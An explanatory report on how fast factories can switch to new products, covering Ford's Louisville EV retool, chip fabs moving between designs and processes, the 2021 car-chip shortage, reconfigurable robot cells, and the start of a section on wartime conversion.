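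Reports since then suggest that the plant is still preparing. In September, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, admitted that "we haven't landed the plane" on mass production (Johnson, 2026, *Ford's $30,000 Fathom EV pickup production launch faces uncertainty*). In late October, Lambert wrote that Ford was still retooling Louisville. It had made more than 5,000 of the large castings at a technical centre in Shelbyville and was sending them to the plant for process tests and prototypes. Lee (2026), in *Ford Built 5,000 Fathom Castings, But None Will Reach Customers*, notes that all of them are for prototypes, though at two per truck they would be enough for about 2,500 trucks.

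Louisville also depends on Ford's new battery plant in Michigan. On 18 November Ford (2026) announced that the plant's first cells were on their way to Louisville, again for prototypes. The company described the shipment as the result of years of work. Full-scale battery manufacturing is due to begin in 2027, according to Kothari's *Ford Fathom’s LFP Batteries Begin Production In Michigan*.

Retooling at Louisville has already taken longer than the 8–10 months that Denain and Rivière cited for it. If Ford keeps to its schedule, it will build the first prototypes with production parts about 12 to 15 months after the last petrol car. The first truck for a customer will come later, possibly close to two years after production stopped if it slips towards the end of 2027.

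Denain and Rivière's general range of 6–10 months for a retool in the United States may still be reasonable for downtime. Fairfax took about ten months and Windsor much less. Louisville is an unusually drastic case in which Ford replaced the vehicle, its structure and the assembly method all at once. Even there, much of the equipment seems to have been in place after eight months. But Denain and Rivière use the range as a "hard latency" before new capacity arrives, so it must also include commissioning.

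Clearing the building took little of the retooling time. Crews emptied the 3-million-square-foot plant by February, in about two months at most. Ford has spent the ten months or so since on construction, installation and testing.

### Recovery after the restart

A plant that has restarted usually makes fewer cars than it should, and worse ones, for some time. The best-known measurements are from the 1980s. Clark and Fujimoto (1991), in *Product Development Performance*, studied 29 development projects at 20 car companies in Japan, the United States and Europe. Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), in *The Machine That Changed the World*, drew on the same research to compare how long plants took to get back to normal after a new model:

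| | Japanese companies | American companies | European volume companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to normal productivity | 4 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| Return to normal quality | 1.4 months | 11 months | 12 months |

American plants recovered their productivity almost as quickly as Japanese ones, but they took far longer to recover their quality. For about half a year, they built cars at the normal pace but with more defects than usual, so output alone would have been a poor sign that a plant had finished its ramp-up.

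Clark and Fujimoto attributed much of the Japanese lead to work done before production began. Japanese companies involved their manufacturing engineers early and built prototypes close to the final car, so they found more of the problems while they were still cheap to fix. They also made fewer late changes to their dies. According to Womack and colleagues, such changes added 10–20% to the cost of dies at Japanese companies and 30–50% at American ones.

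The averages come from a small number of projects, and carmakers have since gained much better simulation and measurement. Ramp-ups can still go badly when the production system is new. Tesla delivered the first Model 3 in July 2017 and planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of that year, but it reached that rate at the end of June 2018. Ford is also trying a new production system at Louisville. If it sells its first Fathom in mid-2027 and then needs five months to reach normal productivity, as American plants did in the 1980s, the plant will have gone about two years without normal output.

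## Can a chip factory switch to other products?

A chip factory can start making a design that is new to it without interrupting its other production, as long as the design suits its existing manufacturing process. Switching to a different type of chip, or to a newer process, usually means installing different tools. In recent cases, companies have taken or planned for between most of a year and a year and a half to make such a switch.

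Chip factories, or fabs, make many different chips with equipment that looks like an extreme case of fixed automation. Their tools can do almost nothing except process wafers, the thin discs of silicon that other machines later cut into chips. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its *Company Profile*. It used 305 manufacturing technologies, an average of about 42 products per technology.

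### Why one process can make many chips

A fab builds chips in layers. For each patterned layer, one tool coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and another projects a pattern onto it from a mask, a plate that carries the design of that layer. Other tools then remove material or add atoms where the film has left the wafer bare. The finished chip's function depends on these patterns, so a fab might use the same silicon, insulators and metals to make controllers for washing machines with one set of masks and for drone motors with another.

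A new design therefore mainly needs new masks. Engineers may also have to adjust some recipes, the stored settings that a tool follows for each step, because a dense pattern can etch at a different rate from a sparse one. They also need a new program for testing the chips. The tools, the materials and the order of the several hundred steps stay the same. A process outlasts the products made with it by years. In 2025, one of TSMC's processes for phone and computer chips was in its sixth year of volume production.

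Designers must follow the rules of the fab's process, such as how narrow a wire can be and how close it can run to the next. The fab's owner supplies these rules along with models of how its transistors behave. A design for one company's process won't normally work on another's, even if both companies use the same name for the generation.

Once a fab has the masks for two designs, it can switch between them in minutes by loading a different mask and recipe. Many fabs run dozens of designs at once, with each batch of wafers following its own route between tools.

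A fab can make circuits with a very wide range of functions, but what those circuits consist of varies very little. A fab can't make a motor or a battery. It can't even make a usable chip by itself, since other plants grow the silicon, and others cut up the wafers and package the chips. Packaging plants can also switch products to some extent. In *Samsung's Cheonan plant reallocates packaging capacity from Exynos to HBM*, Tsai (2026) reports that Samsung is reusing equipment that packaged phone processors at the plant to make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need.

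### What the tools can be set to do

Each tool has adjustable settings, but its hardware limits how far they go.

| Tool | What a recipe can change | What usually requires other hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography scanner (projects the mask's pattern) | exposure, focus, alignment | details finer than its light and optics can print |
| Deposition chamber (adds thin films) | temperature, pressure, gas flow, film thickness | a material for which it has no supply |
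| Plasma etcher (removes material) | gas mixture, power, time | much deeper and narrower holes |
| Ion implanter (fires atoms into the silicon) | dose, energy, angle | energies outside its range |
| Furnace | temperature, time, gas | heating only the surface for a fraction of a second |
| Polisher (flattens the wafer) | pressure, speed, time | a metal that needs different pads and chemicals |

Most production tools take only one size of wafer. Contamination also limits how tools can be reused. Copper is useful for wiring but ruins transistors if it gets into the silicon, so fabs keep the tools that handle copper apart from those used in the early steps.

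The number of each kind of tool matters too. If a new process needs twice as much etching, the etchers become a bottleneck while other tools stand idle, even if every tool can do its job.

A tool one chipmaker no longer needs can still be valuable to another. Samsung has agreed to sell about 300 tools from a closed 200-millimetre wafer fab to South Korea's DB Group, whose own chipmaker is short of capacity, according to *Samsung reportedly sells 300 chipmaking tools to DB Group* (Wang, 2026).

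### Why a small change can mean weeks of testing

Suppose a fab deposits an insulating film 100 nanometres thick, then etches holes through it at 2 nanometres per second, which takes 50 seconds. If engineers change the deposition recipe and the film comes out at 105 nanometres, the same etch stops 5 nanometres short, and the metal that later fills the holes doesn't reach the layer below. They can etch for longer, but that may widen the holes until neighbouring wires touch. Changes can also affect the results of earlier steps. Each hot step makes implanted atoms spread further through the silicon, so extra heat near the end can spoil transistors built weeks earlier.

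After changing part of a chipmaking process, engineers have to requalify it by repeating the measurements and reliability tests that show it still makes good chips. Even a small loss at each step matters because there are so many steps. If a process has 600 steps, each of which leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed, and the faults are independent, only about 55% of the chips work at the end (0.999⁶⁰⁰). At 99.99% per step, about 94% work.

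Requalification is also slow because the results come late. Engineers on a car body line can measure a body soon after they adjust a fixture, but engineers in a fab may have to wait two months to see how a change to an early step affects finished chips. They can measure films along the way and run short sequences of steps on test wafers, but some faults only appear at the end.

Intel's "Copy Exactly" policy shows how seriously chipmakers take small differences. The company perfects a process at one site and then duplicates it at its other factories, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, according to AP's *When Intel says 'Copy Exactly,' it means it* (2006). If a measurement at the new site differs from the original, engineers have to find the cause. They may not compensate by adjusting something else, since that could upset a property nobody is measuring.

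Intel had previously let each factory make improvements when it took over a process. Under that approach, a reliability problem in one generation of chips delayed a new factory's start-up by three months, and the factory took about a year to match the original line's yield, the share of chips that work. Once, the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. After Intel adopted the policy, new factories matched the original yield from their first wafers. Faults still occurred but were easier to find. When metal wires on some chips proved defective, engineers had only two differences to investigate, and within a week they traced the problem to a typing error in a recipe.

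Intel uses the same paint and floor tiles in every factory, an Intel manager says in a talk published as STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024). Intel copied even details that might not matter, such as paint, because its engineers could not predict which ones did, and copying was quicker than finding out. The results come from Intel's own engineers, and better tools may explain part of the improvement. But Intel wanted its engineers to innovate, so it probably had a good reason to ban them from changing even a pipe.

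The same strictness made Intel's factories more flexible in one way. Three sites ran identical processes, so the company could move a product from one to another after checking only the masks.

### How long a new design takes

A mask shop takes several days to a few weeks to make a mask, depending on how fine the pattern is. It can deliver the masks in the order the fab will use them, so production can begin before the set is complete.

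Processing the wafers then takes much longer. A fab needs an average of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, partly because wafers queue between tools, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. The electronics trade association ECIA says a chip of the 28-nanometre generation, which came out around 2011, has 40 to 50 layers, while one of the much newer 5-nanometre generation has about 100. At that rate, the older chip spends roughly 6 to 11 weeks in the fab and the newer one 14 to 21 weeks.

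On the older process, the first chips of a new design therefore arrive about three to four months after the design is finished, including time for masks, packaging and testing. On the newer process, this takes perhaps four to seven months. Fabs can speed up an urgent batch by moving it ahead of others, which delays them. If the chip has a fault, the designers have to correct it and order new masks. Sometimes they only need to change the wiring, which is added last. The fab can then save several weeks by finishing wafers it held back at that stage.

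These times don't include design, which can take more than a year for a complex chip. But the fab loses almost no output, because it can make other products in the meantime.

### Switching to a different kind of chip

Memory companies could use the same processes and equipment to make DRAM and an older type of flash memory, according to Lin in *The memory industry (2)*. DRAM is a computer's fast working memory and needs power to keep its contents, while flash stores files and keeps them without power. Both store data as electric charge in grids of identical cells. In the older type of flash, the cells lay flat on the silicon. This type shared many features with DRAM, including a transistor in each cell and only a few layers of metal wiring.

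Modern flash memory stacks its cells in hundreds of layers, so fabs have to etch extremely deep, narrow holes through the stack, while DRAM makers have concentrated on printing finer patterns. DIGITIMES's *The memory industry (4)* describes this divergence. A company that moves capacity from flash to DRAM today may keep little besides the building. In 2026, Micron executives told investors that the industry was redirecting "cleanroom space" from flash to DRAM, according to Moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 Earnings Conference Call*. A cleanroom, the filtered hall that houses the tools, is expensive and slow to build.

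Samsung's Line 12 at Hwaseong, South Korea, processed 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month of 2D NAND, the older, flat kind of flash memory. In February 2026, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Ends Last 2D NAND Line as Early as March* (2026) relayed a Korean report that the company would soon stop that production and use the line for DRAM. DIGITIMES (2026) reported that the line would do only the final steps, including the metal wiring, on wafers for Samsung's newest DRAM. Wiring is usually coarser than the memory cells, which may be why Samsung chose those steps for an old line.

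Samsung had shut an older flash fab at Hwaseong, apparently this one, and moved the equipment out by the end of July, according to Chen (2026) in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*. If the line stopped at the end of March, Samsung had given up production of 320,000 to 400,000 flash wafers by the end of July. Chen reports that Samsung's capacity for general-purpose DRAM should rise by about 15% by the end of 2026, though upgrades to other lines probably account for some of that. On this schedule, the conversion takes about nine months from the last flash wafer.

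When a fab changes hands, the new owner may have to replace much of its equipment. In Lehi, Utah, Micron made a type of memory called 3D XPoint, which it abandoned in 2021. It agreed to sell the fab for $900 million to Texas Instruments, which makes chips that manage power and process signals in cars and industrial equipment. Shen's *Micron to sell Lehi fab to Texas Instruments* reports that Micron sold or kept about $600 million worth of tools and other assets. SemiAnalysis' *Micron Sells 3D X-Point Lehi, Utah Fab to Texas Instruments For $1.5B* says Texas Instruments would get a "fairly empty" fab and fit it with its own tools during 2022.

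Micron's sale of its fab in Lehi, Utah, to Texas Instruments closed on 22 October 2021 (Micron, 2021). Production had started by 6 December 2022, a little over 13 months later (Texas Instruments, *TI’s latest 300-millimeter wafer fab in Lehi, Utah, begins production*, 2022). Texas Instruments kept the cleanroom and had seven miles of overhead track for carrying wafers. It had also offered jobs to all of Micron's staff there, which fits the argument that fabs depend on tacit knowledge. The company had forecast that the underused fab would cost about $75 million a quarter during 2022 and bring in its first revenue in early 2023 (Texas Instruments, *TI to acquire Micron 300-mm semiconductor factory*, 2021).

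In March 2026, Micron took over a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the contract chipmaker PSMC. Micron (2026) said it would begin refitting the cleanroom for DRAM that month. It expects meaningful shipments from its 2028 financial year, which begins around September 2027, about 18 months after the takeover. TrendForce expects Micron to install a mix of existing and new tools in phases during 2026 and 2027. PSMC also has to move its operations out, as Manufacturing Dive reported, so the refit can't start everywhere at once.

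Both buyers were installing processes they already ran or were developing elsewhere. Texas Instruments also chose fairly old processes for Lehi, from the 65- and 45-nanometre generations. A buyer without a working process would have to develop or license one, and development alone usually takes years.

### Moving to a newer process

Memory makers upgrade their lines every few years to fit more data on each wafer. They can keep many of the tools, but a new generation typically needs better lithography and more steps, and therefore more machines.

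Samsung plans to raise production at its second flash fab in Xi'an, China, from about 10,000 to 50,000 wafers a month within a year. It will do this by moving some lines from its sixth generation of stacked flash to its ninth and adding electroplating equipment, which deposits metal, according to Global Times' *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026). The newspaper, a Chinese state outlet that was promoting investment in China, says a completely new fab takes three to five years.

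Samsung aimed to reach more than 200,000 wafers a month of its newest DRAM generation, 1c, by the end of 2026. It planned to do this by converting lines and installing extra equipment, according to a March news report reposted on SemiWiki (2026). The same report said a new Samsung fab, already under construction, was not expected to reach mass production until late 2028. One older line at Hwaseong was due to skip two generations on its way to 1c, according to *Fab Tracker Q2 25* (2025). TrendForce reported that SK Hynix planned to start mass production of its own 1c DRAM in 2025 and to use it for more than half of its general-purpose DRAM output in South Korea by the end of 2026.

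A company-wide move to a new generation therefore takes one to two years from the start of mass production, which itself follows years of development. An individual line can switch faster. Memory makers rarely disclose how much output a line loses during the switch. They can limit the loss by converting a few tools at a time, but some of it can be permanent, because the same cleanroom produces fewer wafers a month when the process has more steps. Each wafer then holds more data, which normally more than makes up for the lost wafers.

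### The car-chip shortage of 2021

The 2021 shortage of car chips was a severe test of how quickly chip factories could switch products. Carmakers had cancelled orders when sales collapsed in the spring of 2020. By the time they wanted the chips again, the factories were using that capacity to make chips for laptops, phones and other electronics. In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce vehicle production by 7.7 million that year.

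Many of the missing chips were microcontrollers, small processors that run things like brakes and windows. Switching to them was relatively easy because their designs, masks and processes already existed. Chipmakers mostly had to change what they put through their fabs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CBS that his company heard about the shortage in December 2020 and started fitting in more car chips in January. It expected to catch up with its customers' minimum needs by the end of June, about half a year later. Liu put the delay along the whole supply chain at seven to eight months.

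Newer fabs were little help because most car chips used older processes, and moving a chip to a newer process would have meant redesigning it and qualifying it again. The standard reliability tests for car chips include running samples at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and carmakers often want to run their own tests too.

Repairing a chip factory can take months even when its products stay the same. In March 2021, a fire damaged about twenty tools at a fab in Naka, Japan, run by Renesas, a major supplier of car chips. Carmakers and equipment suppliers sent people to help, and Renesas restarted production after four weeks, but it needed about 14 weeks to get back to its previous capacity.

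Carmakers were still short of some chips in 2022, but the shortage lasted longer than the technical switch takes because fabs were full and their owners had commitments to other customers. Winter storms in Texas and pandemic closures at packaging plants in Malaysia worsened the shortage. An owner willing to abandon other customers could have started making more car chips immediately, but the wafers would still have needed weeks in the fab, then packaging and testing.

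## How quickly can a flexible robot cell take on a new product?

In the best-documented trials, engineers took two weeks to two months to set up a flexible robot cell for a new product. Gašpar, Deniša and colleagues, who ran the trials, estimate that two to four days would usually be enough if all the hardware already existed (*Smart hardware integration with advanced robot programming technologies for efficient reconfiguration*, 2020). Most of the time therefore goes on designing and making grippers, fixtures and other equipment for the product.

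### What carries over to a new product

A robot cell is one or more robots with their tools, fixtures, feeders, sensors and guarding, working as a unit. It might fit components into a headlight or load parts into a machine tool. When the product changes, the cell's owner can usually keep some of the equipment.

| Part of the cell | What it does | What a new product usually requires |
|---|---|---|
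| Arm and its controller | moves tools and parts | nothing, if the arm has enough reach, strength and precision |
| Tool changer | lets the arm swap tools automatically | nothing |
| Grippers | hold the parts | new fingers, or a new gripper for a very different part |
| Fixtures | hold the work in an exact position | new fixtures, or new settings if they are adjustable |
| Feeders | present parts one at a time, the right way round | new mechanical feeders, or new software for camera-based ones |
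| Cameras and other sensors | locate and check parts | new recognition data, sometimes new lighting |
| Program | sets the motions and their order | new positions and a new sequence, with some reusable routines |
| Guarding | keeps people safe | a new safety assessment, sometimes a new layout |

The arm's load limit includes the gripper's weight, so an arm that can lift 10 kilograms and has a 3-kilogram gripper can carry a part of at most 7 kilograms. The arm can handle almost any product within such limits.

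Fixtures and feeders are much more specific to particular parts. OMRON (2021), a Japanese maker of automation equipment, explains that the cost and size of part-specific fixtures make it impractical to use the same robot system for many products. Makers of humanoid robots hope to do without many such fixtures.

A vibratory bowl, a common type of feeder, shakes small parts up a spiral track, where ledges shaped to match the part knock back any that lie the wrong way. Malik (2020), in *Robots and COVID-19*, notes that mechanical feeders suit only one part shape and cannot cope with any variation in it. If a camera finds loose parts in a tray instead, engineers can often switch to a new part by changing the software, but the robot has to deal with glare, overlapping parts and parts that roll.

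Fencing off a robot affects its speed as well as the cell's layout. Collaborative robots, which can work beside people without a fence, usually have to move at less than 250 millimetres per second, according to Malik, while a human arm can move at up to 1,500. A fenced robot can move much faster, but workers can't reach in to help it.

People can easily overlook these other components when a robot gets a new job. The Economist cites the electronics manufacturer Foxconn as an example of how a tweak to the code can give a robot a new job. Foxconn took robots that had fitted the round "home" button on iPhones and used them to install microchips. The same arm suits both jobs because both involve placing small, light parts. But a chip is a different shape from a button, so Foxconn presumably also needed new gripper tips and a new way of feeding parts.

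### The arm's share of the cost

The arm accounts for roughly a third of the cost of a typical robot system. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, put worldwide sales in 2017 at about $16 billion for industrial robots and about $48 billion for complete systems, including software, other equipment and engineering. The share varies widely because a robot that stacks boxes needs much less supporting equipment than one that assembles gearboxes. Fixtures alone can make up 10–20% of the cost of a manufacturing system, according to a figure that Gašpar and colleagues cite.

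Engineers' time can cost more than the equipment. At the 2018 World Robot Summit, a competition organised by the Japanese government, teams had to build cells that could assemble a small belt drive. Von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues (2019) surveyed the teams afterwards in *Robots Assembling Machines*. The winners, SDU Robotics from the University of Southern Denmark, spent an estimated 80 person-months on a system whose equipment cost $130,000–140,000. At $10,000 per person-month, the labour would have cost $800,000.

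FA.COM, a Japanese company that used mostly off-the-shelf tools, spent only 6 person-months and came third. The teams made these estimates from memory. SDU Robotics built much of its system from scratch to make it reusable, so a second product would have taken less work. One team still complained that setting up the system, connecting the modules and programming the tasks seemed to take too much effort for such sophisticated hardware.

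Malik found that integrating collaborative robots often takes longer than planned, especially for assembly. The problems that appear late in a project include feeding, fixtures, safety, the need for several grippers, and synchronizing the robot with the other equipment.

### How long programming takes

The traditional way to program a robot is to drive the arm to each position with a handheld controller and store that position. This is slow if the job involves many positions. *Recent progress on programming methods for industrial robots* (Pan, Polden and colleagues, 2012) gives an extreme example. Programming a robot to weld a large vehicle hull took more than eight months, while the welding took 16 hours.

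The estimate that programming took about 360 times as long as welding is based on every hour in eight months, including nights and weekends. With 40-hour weeks, the ratio falls to almost 90. The programming time per hull also depends on how many hulls the factory made. Spread over 500 hulls, eight months of programming comes to less than three working hours each.

Engineers can now prepare much of a program in a simulation while the cell is still making the old product. Software can also calculate the robot's path from a computer model of the part, and AI can write some of the control code. But robots from different makers use different programming languages, and Malik counts more than 30 of them. Real parts also aren't always exactly where the simulation places them, so engineers usually have to adjust the program on the real cell.

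Teaching by demonstration, in which a person leads the arm through the motion by hand, requires much less programming skill. But Malik considers it unsuitable for precise work because the robot can only be as accurate as the person guiding it.

### From General Motors to ReconCell

In the 1980s, General Motors tried to run a plant in Saginaw without people, an early attempt at adaptable automation across a whole factory. GM had been the first company to install a robot arm, about two decades earlier, and its chairman, Roger Smith, wanted a "factory of the future" to help it keep up with Japanese rivals. According to The Economist, the project went far over budget, and the robots had trouble with bumpers, paint and telling car models apart.

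The Economist may have combined events at several plants. GM built the Saginaw plant, known as Vanguard, to make axles, so the problems with bumpers and paint probably occurred at its car assembly plants, such as Hamtramck in Detroit. Carmakers have since largely solved the problem of telling models apart by attaching a tag or code to each car body for the line's PLC to read, so the robot doesn't need to recognise the car.

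ReconCell, a European Union project that ended in 2019, had the more modest aim of making a single cell adaptable enough for small and medium-sized companies, which often make too few of each product to justify a robot. The target was batches of about 1,000 units, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

The resulting cell, described earlier, had two robot arms, a bolted frame, automatic tool exchange and plug-in modules, each with its own small computer. The gripper could take different fingers, which the team designed with software and 3D-printed.

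The team saved money mainly by leaving motors and sensors out of the adjustable equipment and using the robot to move it. One fixture was a small platform on six legs of adjustable length. To reposition it, the robot attached itself to the top, the brakes in the legs released, the robot moved the platform, and the brakes locked again. A robot could also pull itself along a rail by gripping a fixed point, which took 4 to 12 seconds. It returned to the same place to within 0.2 millimetres, which is good enough for a lot of assembly work but coarser than the arm's accuracy of 0.1 millimetres.

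Workers also used the robots for calibration, which means measuring exactly where each piece of equipment is. A worker guided the arm to a coupling on a new module and locked the two together. The controller then calculated the module's position from the angles of the arm's joints. Workers taught assembly motions by hand as well, and the system stored each one in a database under a name, so they could replace one motion without rewriting the program that put the motions in order.

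### What ReconCell achieved

The team set up the cell for five groups of products from different companies. It did not count the set-up times for the first two, car headlights and a motorised actuator for furniture, because it developed those set-ups at the same time as the cell. It estimated the set-up times for the other three from the dates of the first and last changes to the main program.

| Product | Set-up time | Assembly time in the cell | Existing assembly time |
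|---|---|---|---|
| Car headlight, model X07 | not comparable | 2 min 25 s | 1 min 5 s |
| Car headlight, model X82 | not comparable | 1 min 53 s | 41 s |
| Furniture actuator | not comparable | 6 min 53 s | about 1 min |
| Gripper for mounting glass | about 40 days | 4 min 51 s | no comparison |
| Airport runway lights | 61 days, including Christmas | 1 min 22 s to 1 min 51 s | no comparison |
| Electronic device | 15 days | 4 min 47 s | no comparison |

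Gašpar and colleagues conclude that two weeks to a month is achievable with focused work. This is somewhat optimistic, as two of the three trials took longer than a month. The researchers found that hardware had the greatest effect on set-up time, because every product needed new tools and modules. The people doing the work had designed the cell, so an ordinary factory's staff would probably have been slower. But the last trial was the quickest, possibly because the team had more practice and more modules to reuse.

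Once the team had everything it needed for two products, switching between them was much faster. The cell could switch between variants, such as the two headlights, in minutes without human help. Switching between different kinds of product, such as runway lights and electronic devices, took tens of minutes, and people had to rebuild parts of the frame and bring in new tools.

The Slovenian company ELVEZ, which supplied the headlight trial, is the kind of manufacturer that might benefit from a flexible cell. It uses a separate large assembly machine for each headlight model and has to keep each machine for at least five years after regular production ends to make spare parts a few times a year. According to I4MS's *Assembly of automotive light housings @ ELVEZ*, the ReconCell system cut switching time from hours to four minutes. I4MS, an EU programme that promotes such projects, puts the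 cost at €225,000 and the expected payback time at a year and a half.

The trial took 469 days to implement, mostly because the researchers were still inventing the fixtures and the rest of the cell. They estimated that testing and quality assurance would have taken a month if all the modules had been ready.

The cell worked reliably enough for a car supplier. It assembled 40 pairs of headlights in a row without a failure, while a company representative measured the height of a screw and a heat shield. Carmakers judge such results with an index called *C*pk:

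*C*pk = (distance from the average to the nearest permitted limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

A higher value means fewer parts will fall outside the limits. The company required more than 1.33, and the cell scored 1.40 on both measurements.

But the cell took more than twice as long per headlight as the existing process, so its quick changeovers only save time on small batches. Suppose it cuts a changeover from three hours to four minutes, saving 176 minutes. It then loses 72 to 80 seconds on every headlight, which cancels the saving after about 130 to 150 headlights. In a batch of 1,000, the slower assembly adds 20 to 22 hours. ELVEZ could still save money on such a batch because the cell needs fewer workers. For the furniture actuator, the company and the researchers decided that the product had to be redesigned before a robot could assemble it fast enough.

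Other flexible cells are slow too. Duarte, Neves and Neto (2024), in *Benchmarking human-robot collaborative assembly tasks*, compared how quickly people and a robot assembled a model city from 3D-printed parts. People took about two minutes on average, while the robot took almost eight, including an estimated 50 seconds for changing tools. Screws were a major cause of the delay because the robot had to move slowly to line them up. The robot also skipped a step that required two hands.

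### Products disclosed at the last minute

ReconCell's engineers knew their products well in advance, but teams at the World Robot Summit had to deal with changes at short notice. The organisers described five levels of adaptability, which Yokokohji, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *World robot summit 2020 assembly challenge*, set out as follows:

| Level | Time to set up for a new product | Equipment the owner can reuse |
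|---|---|---|
| 1 | no new product intended | none |
| 2 | one month | only the robots |
| 3 | one week | at least half |
| 4 | two days | all of it, rearranged |
| 5 | same day | all of it |

They placed many of the robot systems then in use at level 1 and thought existing technology could reach level 2. The competition aimed for level 4. ReconCell's set-up times mostly match level 2, although ReconCell reused more than just the robots.

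In 2018, robots from sixteen teams had 20 minutes to assemble a belt drive consisting of a motor, a shaft, pulleys and a belt on a base plate. Untrained people need 6 to 8 minutes, or about 4 with some practice. On another day, the robots had to assemble the same unit plus a version with unfamiliar parts. The organisers disclosed its specifications the day before and handed over its parts two hours before the attempt. In the hardest version, a chain and sprockets replaced the belt and pulleys.

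Only FA.COM completed the original belt drive during the competition. It took 50 minutes and seven restarts on the day of the surprise parts, after the robot had dropped a screw and struggled with the belt. In an exhibition a day later, the same cell needed less than 20 minutes. The winners, SDU Robotics, scored less than 30% of the available points overall, but their approach to new products was promising. They brought 3D printers and could produce new gripper fingers, fixtures and assembly code within a day.

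The failures had many causes. According to von Drigalski and colleagues, teams that relied on precise fixtures lost time switching between tasks, while teams that relied on sensors had trouble with camera calibration and lighting. Some collaborative robots couldn't push hard enough to insert tight parts because their safety systems limited the force. The teams had also devoted only about 5% of their preparation, on average, to the surprise parts, and many programmed what they could on the day.

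The pandemic delayed the next competition until September 2021. The organisers had decided that it was unrealistic to surprise teams with unknown parts, because nobody can prepare a gripper for a part they have never seen. This time, the surprise product used the same parts in a different arrangement, with two upright plates swapped left to right and the motor's off-centre shaft at a different height. Teams received the details two days in advance. They could also choose a harder version with pulleys of other sizes, from a list the organisers had published a month earlier.

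None of the seven teams on site completed a surprise product, and only one completed the normal belt drive. The winners, ROBO-SUPPO plus, scored 225 out of 650 points overall. On the day of the surprise product, the top three teams scored 74, 30 and 6 out of 300. Scores were low partly because 130 of those points were reserved for teams that assembled both products perfectly and quickly.

Attaching the motor was especially difficult because it was heavy and round, and the robot had to line up both the off-centre shaft and the screw holes. Teams tried this six times on the surprise products and failed every time. One team had arranged its two robots asymmetrically, so operations that had worked on the normal product were harder on the mirrored version. Another team had successfully practised inserting motor cables at its own site, but the competition's cables seemed to bend slightly differently.

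Small error rates also add up. The belt drive required eleven subtasks, so a robot that succeeded at each one 90% of the time would succeed at all eleven in less than a third of its attempts.

The top teams handled the new arrangement very differently. ROBO-SUPPO plus used standard industrial controllers and had to change almost all of its programs. Garage Robotics, in second place, 3D-printed new fixtures on site. O2AC, in third, generated the robots' motions automatically from computer models, which Yokokohji and colleagues thought might eventually allow a same-day response. But O2AC scored only 6 points on the day of the surprise product, because its cell couldn't reliably carry out the new motions that its software quickly worked out.

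The teams received drawings and had to enter them into their systems by hand. A similar competition, held at international robotics conferences with help from the US standards agency NIST, provides computer models of the new task board at the start, according to NIST's *grasping and manipulation competition manufacturing track task rules*. A factory would normally have such models too, so results under the Japanese rules may slightly understate what automatic planning could do. The pandemic also left some teams short of people and preparation time.

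For the December 2025 competition, the organisers replaced assembly with a simpler task, packing everyday goods of irregular shapes into boxes. They judged speed, flexibility and cost, including how well each system adapted to new products (World Robot Summit's *WRS2025 Manufacturing Robotics Challenge*). They did not award the prize for the most agile system, which the Japanese version of the results calls the surprise task prize (World Robot Summit's *モノづくりロボットチャレンジ 閉幕・競技結果速報！* (2025)). They gave no reason, so we can't tell from the result how close the best team came.

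### Learned and automatically planned motions

Newer methods have cut the time needed to produce a robot's motions to hours or less. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, the robotics software company Intrinsic and University College London published RoboBallet, a system that can plan the movements of eight arms sharing a workspace and 40 tasks. It plans within seconds, even for layouts it has not encountered before. However, the arms only have to reach each position without colliding, and don't have to insert or fasten anything.

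Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) dealt with contact between parts in *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning*. A person first demonstrated the task, then watched the robot practise and took over when it went wrong. The robot learned from its own attempts and from the corrections. On most tasks, its success rate was close to 100% after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The tasks included inserting memory cards into a circuit board and fitting a belt over pulleys, a step that the belt drive in Japan also required.

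At about two hours per operation, a robot could learn the eleven subtasks of the belt drive in 22 hours, or roughly three working days. This estimate is rough because some operations would take longer and the robot would also have to learn to recover from errors between them. Suitable grippers, fixtures and feeders would also have to be ready. ReconCell's estimate of two to four days for a new product also depended on having this equipment ready, so the main advantage of learning may be greater reliability at difficult operations.

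Robot makers report even shorter times. The Chinese company AgiBot announced in November 2025 that its robots could learn new skills in tens of minutes on a pilot line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. This is the company's own figure, and it covers training a robot on a skill rather than preparing a whole cell for a new product.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the installation work. *Removing Infrastructure Barriers in Human-Robot Collaboration Through Wireless Reconfigurable Cells* (2026) describes a cell that connects its robot controller, sensors and control computer over a 5G mobile network. The researchers set it up at sites in Hungary and Norway and tested it on a ball valve. A person took the valve apart and put it back together while the robot sorted the parts and handed them over. A camera tracked progress, and an augmented-reality display showed the next step.

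## How fast did factories switch products in the Second World War and the COVID-19 pandemic?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, General Motors delivered its first ventilators a month after its first call with the company that designed them. In the Second World War, Ford finished its first bomber at Willow Run, Michigan, 17 months after breaking ground, and took almost three years in total to reach the production rate it had promised. Ford had to build and equip a factory first, while GM's workers could assemble ventilators by hand to an existing design.

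### How much of the car industry's machinery was useful

The United States entered the war in December 1941. According to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, the country stopped making civilian cars from February 1942 to October 1945. Arms makers had already ordered nearly all the most important new machine tools (powered machines that cut or shape metal), so the government wanted manufacturers to use the machine tools they already had.

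Converting factories to war production was difficult. Philip Reed, a senior official, told trade journalists that the existing tools "aren't adapted for the work", according to the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942). Officials planned to search the shops of companies that were short of materials and combine machines from several of them into one usable set. Some plants had already switched successfully. A maker of orange squeezers now made gauges, a beverage-container plant made oxygen tanks, and a fishnet mill made camouflage nets. The new products were simple or close to what the plants already made.

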